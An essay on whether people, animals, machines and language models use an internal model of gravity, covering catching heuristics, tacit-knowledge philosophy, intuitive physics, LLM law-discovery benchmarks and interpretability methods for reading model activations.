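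McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that fielders may know where the ball will land without using that knowledge. The physicist Peter Brancazio observed that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to where it will land and wait for it (cited in Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, 2016). The rule can't explain this, because it requires seeing the ball.

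In 1995 Michael McBeath and two colleagues proposed a rival rule, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line. To do this, the fielder keeps the ratio of tan α to tan β constant, where β is the sideways angle between the ball and the place it was hit from. Neither rule uses a value for gravity. A virtual-reality experiment by Fink and colleagues in 2009 favoured the other rule, in which tan α rises steadily, according to *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025).

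Some balls don't move as the rules assume. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes very high balls whose paths loop near the top, and links them to the trouble even professionals occasionally have with seemingly routine catches. In a loop, the ball's horizontal motion reverses, so a ball that was approaching a fielder briefly moves away. The difficulty fits the idea that fielders rely on a rule, but an internal simulation that ignored spin would fail on these balls too.

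### Catching in orbit

The best-known evidence for an internal model of gravity comes from astronauts aboard a space shuttle. According to Faint (2001), in *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws*, McIntyre and colleagues had them catch a 400-gram ball that started 1.6 metres above the hand and moved down at one of three speeds. On Earth gravity speeds up such a ball, but in orbit its speed stays the same, so it takes much longer to arrive:

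| Starting speed | Time to reach the hand on Earth | Time to reach the hand in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.50 s | 2.29 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.42 s | 0.94 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.59 s |

On Earth, people began rotating the forearm about 0.2 seconds before contact. In orbit, the biceps tensed too early, as if the ball were about to speed up.

Suppose the brain sees the ball's height and speed correctly but assumes that gravity is acting, and it starts the movement when it expects contact in τ seconds. If the ball's speed is v, it is then vτ + ½gτ² above the hand. Because the speed is actually constant, the ball arrives ½gτ²/v seconds later than expected, and the movement is early by that amount. With τ = 0.2, the movement would be 0.28 seconds early for the slowest ball and 0.07 seconds early for the fastest.

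However, a catcher could also move too early without assuming anything about acceleration, for example by learning to move when a ball is a metre above the hand. On Earth, this rule would start the movement between 0.19 and 0.22 seconds before the ball arrives at all three speeds, which is good timing. In orbit, it would start the movement 1.43 seconds before the slowest ball arrives and 0.37 seconds before the fastest. Moving early therefore shows that the astronauts were still using something suited to Earth's gravity, but it could be a learned distance rather than a value for g. How early they moved is better evidence of which one they used.

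Jörges and López-Moliner (2017) report in *Gravity as a Strong Prior* that the astronauts still moved too early on the 9th and 15th days of the mission, though more smoothly than on the 3rd. According to Faint, the early movement also became smaller, and a later movement appeared just before contact. McIntyre and colleagues suggest that the laboratory's floor, ceiling and overhead lights helped keep the astronauts using their model of Earth's gravity.

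*Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* argues that people who relied entirely on sight would have corrected the error with practice, because the visual system measures constant speed reliably and people can intercept targets that move horizontally at constant speed. This is a good argument against the idea that people use only visual feedback, though the astronauts had no special training in the task between tests. The task was easy enough that they caught the ball every time despite bad timing, so a record of catches would not have shown that they expected the wrong motion.

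### Training, brain stimulation and hidden balls

On the ground, Zago and colleagues had people punch a ball as it dropped behind a screen that showed a ball descending at constant speed. People's timing improved within five or six attempts, then levelled off, and was still worse than under normal gravity. Their timing for normally accelerating balls stayed the same. The researchers concluded that people had kept their model of Earth's gravity and were just waiting longer before they moved. Waiting until about 0.12 seconds before expected contact, instead of 0.2, would reduce the error for a ball at 0.7 metres per second from 0.28 to about 0.1 seconds.

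Baurès and colleagues criticised the set-up because, for the slowest balls, people had only 24 milliseconds in which to hit the real ball, although the slower ball on the screen made it look as if they had 214. Zago and colleagues replied that people were also early for the fastest balls, for which the two times were nearly equal.

An experiment on aircraft gives better evidence that the expectation concerns gravity itself. People who were briefly weightless while the aircraft flew in an arc expected descending targets to slow down and rising ones to speed up, as if gravity were pulling upwards. Jörges and López-Moliner explain that each weightless period follows one of stronger gravity, and the inner ear responds to the sudden change with a signal for upward gravity. A learned distance of one metre couldn't account for this reversal. The experiment is close to an intervention on an internal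 gravity variable, because changing the signal for gravity's direction changed people's expectations in the way physics requires.

Other researchers have looked for the brain regions involved. Scientific American's *Can't Get g Out of My Head* describes a study in which people predicted a bouncing ball's return better when the ball obeyed normal gravity. Brain scans showed them using the vestibular cortex, which processes signals about balance. According to Jörges and López-Moliner, magnetic stimulation of the nearby temporoparietal junction made people worse at intercepting objects with normal gravity but not objects with reversed gravity. Patients with damage to the same area had a similar problem. These results show that the region helps people respond to objects falling under normal gravity, but not that it stores a number for g.

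People also seem to rely more on their expectation of Earth's gravity when they can't see the ball. *Catching What We Can't See* tested this by hiding part of the flight of simulated baseballs that moved as if gravity were absent or doubled. People expected the hidden balls to arrive earlier than they did when gravity was absent, and later than they did when it was doubled.

But people can also work with gravities other than Earth's. *The Martian* (2017) found that people who briefly watched a projectile in an unfamiliar virtual gravity could accurately predict where it would land. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* notes that people adapt to other gravities within a few trials but still perform better with Earth's. Jörges and López-Moliner therefore describe Earth's gravity as a "strong prior", an expectation that the brain weights heavily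 when combining it with sensory information.

### Outfielders under slightly wrong gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner brought these ideas back to the fielder. Their model uses the ball's known diameter s, the angle θ that it fills in the fielder's view, and the rate α̇ at which the angle of gaze begins to rise. The ball's distance is roughly s/θ and its upward speed is α̇s/θ, so the flight will last

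T = 2sα̇/(gθ).

A football 22 centimetres across spans an angle of 0.0055 radians at 40 metres. If the angle of gaze begins to rise by 0.43 radians per second, the flight time T is about 3.5 seconds. Multiplying T by the ball's horizontal speed gives the landing point, and the fielder updates both estimates while running. Unlike the optical rules, this model requires a value for gravity. If gravity is 10% stronger than the fielder believes, he will overestimate the length of a 40-metre flight by 4 metres.

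The researchers analysed the movements of 11 people who ran to intercept virtual footballs under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The balls came from 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where each person started. Under stronger gravity, people's paths took them further from the ball, as the model predicts if they overestimate the flight time. In simulations, the optical rule changed the forward paths in the opposite direction, and it failed to match people's paths even with extra adjustable parameters.

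The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. With those weights, the error in the landing point under stronger gravity would be about 0.7 metres instead of 4, so people had evidently picked up most of the change by watching. They had to press a button when they thought the ball would arrive, and it disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Their timing fitted a weight of about 0.5 on Earth's gravity, which again suggests people rely more on it when the ball is hidden.

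This is the most direct evidence against a purely optical rule, because the two accounts predict nearly the same paths under normal gravity. But people ran only a short distance and never learned whether they had reached the right place. A landing-point estimate may matter less on a 10-metre run with the ball in view throughout. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the weights as a description of the information people use, and don't claim that the brain represents and combines them in this way. According to the University of Barcelona, they are now building the model into artificial neural networks to compare with people.

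### Fish that aim at a landing point

Archerfish shoot insects off leaves with jets of water, which no other fish can do, according to *The archerfish predictive C-start*. Competitors are usually waiting nearby, so an archerfish has to reach the falling insect's landing point quickly. It watches the start of the fall and turns towards where the insect will land, sometimes after only 40 milliseconds.

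In one experiment, researchers occasionally let a fly slide along a glass plate instead of falling. The fish turned to where the fly would have landed, given its height, speed and direction, so they couldn't have been steering by feedback from the fall. Without air resistance, an object that starts at height h with horizontal speed v travels a horizontal distance of v√(2h/g) before landing. If it starts 29 centimetres above the water at 1.78 metres per second, it lands 43 centimetres away.

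*Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* (Krause, Schulze and Schuster, 2025) tested whether this skill is fixed. Six adult fish watched a disc move on a screen above their tank. Partway through its path, after the fish would normally have decided where to turn, the disc swerved by about 40°. Food then arrived 15 centimetres from where a falling object would have landed. At first the fish turned to the usual landing point, but after more than 1,750 trials over 55 days they turned to where the food would arrive, even when the disc vanished before the swerve.

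The researchers then changed the disc's height, speed or size. The fish's first 30 turns in each new condition were already correct, so the fish were not using a table with a separate entry for each trained case. Later the fish learned to use the normal rule for triangles while keeping the new rule for discs, and at least three of them could use both.

The fish's turns are strong evidence of prediction but weaker evidence of a model of gravity. A smooth function fitted to the training cases could also give the right answer at nearby heights and speeds, as the launcher's cubic curve does between 2 and 8 metres. The fish also learned a rule that no falling object obeys, so they probably have a flexible way of relating early motion to a reward point, which experience with falling prey had adjusted to gravity before the experiment.

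Male hoverflies use a less flexible method. When a female passes, the male turns onto a course on which his acceleration will bring him to her. Krause and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which males acted as if every target had the size and speed of a typical female, and made predictable errors when a target differed. The prediction works because the assumed size and speed suit the usual target, much as the launcher's single constant suits one launch speed on one planet.

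### When feedback is enough

Belousov and colleagues used a simulated catcher to show how both sides in the dispute could be right about behaviour. The catcher has a model of the ball's flight, a parabola disturbed by random noise, and sees the ball most clearly when looking straight at it. At each moment it plans the movements that best balance getting near the ball, being sure of its position and saving energy. It makes the first movement, looks again and plans again.

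In one simulation, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. Nobody had programmed the optical rules into the catcher, but tan α rose steadily along its path and the ball's image followed a straight line. When the ball flew over the catcher's head and the catcher couldn't run backwards fast enough, it turned away, ran towards the predicted landing point and then looked back, which broke all the optical rules.

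The researchers then varied the reaction delay and the reliability of the catcher's predictions. With a long delay and reliable predictions, the catcher ran straight to the landing point. With less reliable predictions, it turned back several times to check on the ball. With a long delay and poor predictions, it missed. *Computational elements of natural vision* presents this as an answer to the question of how people using separate rules would decide when to switch between them.

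The simulation weakens an argument against internal models. The fielders in McLeod and Dienes's film kept tan α rising steadily, but so did the simulated catcher, which predicted the ball's flight. The simulation doesn't show that real fielders predict the ball's flight, because a person could keep tan α rising steadily without a model. Aguado and López-Moliner add that the simulated catcher works with positions in metres, and that Belousov and colleagues don't explain how a person would get these positions from vision.

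A feedback rule is enough when the catcher can keep the ball in view, move fast enough to correct errors, and react in a small fraction of the flight time. An outfielder who takes 0.2 seconds to react loses only 7% of a 3-second flight. The same delay would take up half of the time a baseball batter has, which is about 0.4 seconds. *Ball-Flight Viewing Duration and Estimates of Passing Height in Baseball* puts the time for deciding on and planning a swing at under a quarter of a second, and suggests that batters may rely heavily on internal models. The launcher is the extreme case because it can't correct anything after it fires.

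## Doing and saying: physical skill without the stated law, and the law without the skill

An outfielder can catch fly balls for years without being able to say how, and a physicist who can derive the ball's path may drop it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as catch a ball, from knowing that something is true, such as that the ball accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. He rejected the idea that skilled people consult a rule before they act. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever begin.

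Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a fielder who knows how to catch knows that a particular way of moving is a way to catch the ball. But he need not be able to put this into words, so both sides accept that a person can have the skill without being able to state the law.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularised the term "tacit knowledge", used cycling as an example. A cyclist who leans at an angle φ while riding at speed v keeps her balance if she turns in a circle of radius v²/(g tan φ). For a lean of 5°, that is 29 metres at 5 metres per second and 7.3 metres at half that speed. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and that learning the rule doesn't teach anybody to ride. But planets also conform to Newton's law, and we don't say they know it tacitly, so a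 claim that a person or a network has tacit knowledge of a rule needs a stricter test than whether their behaviour conforms to it.

### When a system knows a rule tacitly

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a test for knowledge of language in 1981. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another gives the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both theories fit everything a competent speaker says. Evans held that she tacitly knows the shorter theory if, for each word, she has a single inner state that explains her understanding of every sentence containing it. The way she learns and loses words provides evidence of this. If she picks up a new name from a couple of sentences, she should understand it with all ten predicates, and if an injury destroys her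 grasp of one word, she should lose all the sentences that contain it.

Martin Davies generalized the condition in 1987. In his version, if a theory uses one axiom to derive many results, a single state in the speaker must be the common cause of the corresponding abilities.

The launcher can be put in the same position. Suppose it has to hit a target 8 metres away at any of ten launch speeds on any of ten planets. One launcher stores 100 angles, and a second stores ten strengths of gravity and calculates each angle with the range formula. They make identical throws. But if a fault corrupts the second launcher's value for Mars, it misses at all ten speeds there, while a fault in one of the first launcher's angles spoils a single throw. If a test throw on a new planet at 10 metres per second and 45° travels 27 metres, gravity there must be about 3.7 metres per second squared. With that value,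 the second launcher can aim correctly at every speed, while the first needs ten new angles.

A fitted cubic shows why a common cause isn't enough by itself. Each coefficient affects the angle at every distance, but none corresponds to a step in a derivation from Newton's laws. Davies's condition therefore excludes the cubic, as the intervention tests on networks would.

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A man who believes a food is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, warn a friend or murder an enemy, while a rat that has learned to avoid the food can only avoid it. By this standard, a launcher that stores gravity as a single number and uses it only to aim has tacit knowledge of gravity at most.

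### What people draw and what they do

Psychologists have found that many people's physical skills are better than their understanding of physics. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball rolls in a straight line because no sideways force acts on it after it leaves the tube. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did for a spiral one. McCloskey argued that many people believe something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that keeps it on its course until the force fades.

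The errors don't simply decrease with age. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave a similar task to students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the students, and school-aged children did worse. Another common error is to believe that an object dropped by a moving person falls straight down, when it actually keeps the person's forward speed. Krist (2000), in *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, found that many children give up this belief between the ages of 8 and 12 without being taught. Practice at throwing doesn't remove such errors. In *Understanding projectile acceleration* (2000), up to half the participants in written tests thought that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand.

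Horst Krist and two colleagues compared action with judgment in 1993. Children and adults pushed a ball off a horizontal platform so that it would land on a target on the floor. For a platform of height h and a target a distance d away, the correct speed is d√(g/2h). To hit a target 1 metre away, the ball needs a speed of 3.1 metres per second from a height of half a metre, but 2.2 from a height of 1 metre, because it takes longer to fall. Even young children pushed the ball at speeds that varied with height and distance in roughly the right way. When they had to indicate the speed on a scale instead, many ignored the height or thought that a higher platform required a faster push.

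People can also hold a mistaken belief about physics without it affecting their physical skill. Many people think that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. According to the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, this belief affects their predictions about falls they can't see, but they still close their hands on a falling ball at the right moment, whatever its mass.

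Comparisons between studies can mislead, because people may understand some parts of physics better than others. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, therefore gave the same 32 students three forms of one problem, in which a ball swings on a cord that is then cut. The ball drops straight down if the cord is cut at the end of a swing, when the ball is momentarily still, and follows a parabola if the cord is cut at the lowest point. A real pendulum with the same timing as the one in the study would be about 1.55 metres long, and a ball released at its lowest point would land just over a metre to the side after falling 1 metre.

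In the catching task, students watched the ball swing on a screen and moved a bucket to where they expected it to land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen didn't show the fall, only whether the ball landed in the bucket. Afterwards, the students drew the ball's path on four printed diagrams.

Smith and colleagues compared the results with a model that applies Newton's equations with slight errors in distance and with uncertainty that grows as the fall gets longer. This model fitted the catching and releasing of 24 of the 32 students better than any of four rival models. Only 7 students drew paths that were even roughly right. Of the 24 whose actions the Newtonian model fitted best, 12 drew the ball leaving in a straight line at an angle. The students tended to make the same errors when catching, but their drawing errors varied much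 more from student to student.

This is strong evidence that the students used different knowledge to draw the ball's path than to catch the ball, but weaker evidence for what they used to catch it. Three of the rival models predicted straight paths and the fourth an impetus path. Smith and colleagues point out that a rival with a curved path would have matched the Newtonian model, so a well-fitted curve from release point to landing point could also explain the catches. The drawing task also came last and used still pictures, but a second experiment makes the pictures an unlikely explanation for the difference between drawing and catching. Watching the pendulum move changed what people drew because it gave them more information about the ball's speed, but it didn't make them use more accurate physics.

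The results also count against a single folk theory of motion. None of the 32 students drew an impetus path, and Smith and colleagues count only 11% of participants who did so in a 1981 version of the drawing task. In Evans's terms, the students' knowledge of falling is more like the rat's than the man's, because they could use it to place a bucket or cut a cord but not to draw the path.

### Language models that can state the law

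Language models often have the opposite problem. Their training data contains many statements of Newton's law of gravitation, and they can repeat it on request, but they may not be able to use it.

Vafa and colleagues, who found that their orbit transformer didn't extrapolate by Newton's law, ran a small test of this on three 2025 reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems. It was given the strength of the force on the planet at ten positions and had to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor.

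The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, but it called the values "outcomes" and didn't identify them as forces. A model therefore had to guess that an inverse-square law might apply. That guess is easy to check. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law, this product stays the same throughout the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

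The example also shows a weakness in the test. The force at the last position is only about 11% stronger than at that labelled point, so a straight line through the labelled values would do nearly as well as Newton's law. A model may do poorly on such an orbit because it never did the 440 calculations, rather than because it followed a different law. The test shows that these models didn't reliably apply a law they could state, but it doesn't show why.

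Later tests use newer models and laws that no textbook contains. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, some of which come from invisible particles or change over time. A language model places particles, chooses their starting velocities and gets noisy measurements of where they go. After several rounds, it submits a Python function that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes if the function's error is under 10% of the variation in the particles' paths and another model gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert-written rubric.

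GPT-5.5 made the best predictions, with a typical error of 0.002, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet Claude passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5, and 50% compared with 36% when each had five attempts. After the fourth round of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settles on a type of law early and then adjusts the numbers. That may be right, but the two models' average explanation scores, 0.61 and 0.59, are too close to show that either explains better. There is stronger evidence that a model can write a program that predicts well while describing the world's physics wrongly.

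Both models were instructed to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that instruction. They could push, throw and drop balls and boxes in a simulated room, and build their own instruments. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was altered. A model's report counted as a discovery if it stated the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments supported all its claims.

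GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models made none. In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw stops the force for a while. When the ball started moving again by itself, GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned experiment and worked out the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan after seeing a similar restart. Telling GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws, and giving it a clue about each scene, raised its success rate to 28.6%.

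Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, about as often as GPT-6 Astra's 19%, but none of Claude's reports passed the check on evidence. The check distinguishes stating a law from establishing it, but it is strict. A single unsupported claim can fail a whole report, so a score of zero doesn't mean that Claude was only guessing. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agents didn't consistently choose the best of the laws they had proposed.

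### Whether a model can state what it has learned

A language model learns textbook physics from written statements, so a harder test is whether it can put into words something it learned only from examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the examples gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The fine-tuned model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In another task, models trained on inputs and outputs of a simple function could write a definition of it. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated structures.

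Unlike the students with the pendulum, the models could use what they had learned in a new kind of task. But Paris and simple functions had already appeared in their earlier training, so they only had to connect the examples with something they could already describe. A similar test for the launcher would be to fine-tune a language model on distances and angles, then ask it for the formula. At best, the model could report the value of v²/g, since the examples don't determine gravity separately from launch speed.

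Later work extended this from facts to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned in fine-tuning. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never mentioned risk.

Describing one's behaviour is easier than describing the computation behind it. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. A review of the underlying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compares the last-digit features to a memorised table. One of them responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. But when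 researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Other models use equally unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations. Rotations can produce the last digit of a sum. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36° apart around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, then 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

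Claude described a correct way to add, but it wasn't the method Claude had used. It presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people and learned to add by predicting answers, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. The same could happen with gravity. If a language model correctly guesses where a ball will land and explains its guess with Newton's laws, the explanation shows that it can state the laws, but is poor evidence that it used them.

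### Translating activations into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, which avoids relying on that model's own explanation. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on model-auditing tests, and they worked on kinds of activations that weren't in their training. But their answers don't show how certain they are, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) repeats their developers' warning that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

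Training an oracle requires examples with known answers. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need such examples. One model turns an activation h into text, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The two models first learn from ordinary summaries, after which the reconstructions capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations. By the end of training, they capture 60–80%.

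The researchers also tested whether the text is related to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the text suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. Claude's line changed accordingly about half the time. This is the same kind of intervention as those on small physics networks, except that the direction comes from editing text instead of from a probe.

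However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth. If a passage is about a dynasty, the text may name a king the passage never mentions, presumably because the wrong name barely harms the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such false claims usually get the theme right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring words are more often true. Anthropic reports that the texts become more informative during training, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims doesn't fall. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved, even though the texts also became more useful for making predictions.

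This pattern of errors is a problem for studying implicit physics. A text that correctly reported the theme "gravity" would add little, since a problem about orbits obviously involves gravity. The important question is whether the model computes a force that falls with the square of the distance or fits an ellipse, and the texts get this kind of detail wrong. The texts are better treated as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

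Newer tools may be more accurate. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved method for reading a model's intermediate concepts as words, but presents it as preliminary. Such tools are becoming more important because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

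### What a stated law adds

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only implicit knowledge, because the orbit network from which they could read the force never outputs Newton's equations. Even if such a network predicts well, a stated law has at least one use that skill at throwing doesn't, because you can combine it with other laws to answer a question nobody has practised.

Newton applied his law of gravity to the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so an inverse-square law predicts that it accelerates towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared. An object moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². For the Moon, with a radius of 384,000 kilometres and a period of 27.3 days, this is also 0.0027. Practice with a launcher would not produce this comparison, because it requires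 the law of gravity as a separate premise.

If the comparison had failed, Newton would have known that something was wrong with his premises. The owner of a trained network can learn from a bad throw only that the network is wrong somewhere. Other people can also test a stated law in conditions its author never considered.

A stated law isn't necessary for transfer, though. The archerfish that learned a new landing rule applied it at once to new heights and speeds without stating it. A stated law isn't sufficient either, as the force test on language models showed. Adding "remember to use Newton's law" to a prompt runs into Ryle's regress, because it supplies another rule, and the model still has to recognise where that rule applies and carry it out.

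Running code solves part of this problem. Suppose a language model controls the launcher and, for each target, writes and runs a short program that simulates throws. If the launcher always fires at the angle the program returns, we don't need a probe to find the model of gravity, because anyone can read the value of g in the program and change it. The arrangement also passes Davies's test, because one line of code is responsible for the effect of gravity on every throw. It matches the picture that Ryle rejected for people, in which an agent consults a rule and then acts. There is no regress, because the computer runs the program without consulting a further rule.

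Even with a program, it still takes skill to measure the distance, choose the right law and notice when the results don't fit. Every model in *DiscoverPhysics* submitted its law as a program, and the best still failed in half the worlds. The program also shows only how the system that runs it gets an answer. If the same language model guesses an angle without writing code, it may use a completely different method, as it does when it adds two numbers.

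Writing and running a program also takes too long for some tasks, such as hitting a baseball. Engineers can avoid the delay by running the simulator in advance and training a small network on its answers. The network will be fast enough, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it represents the physical law or has only learned which angles to output.
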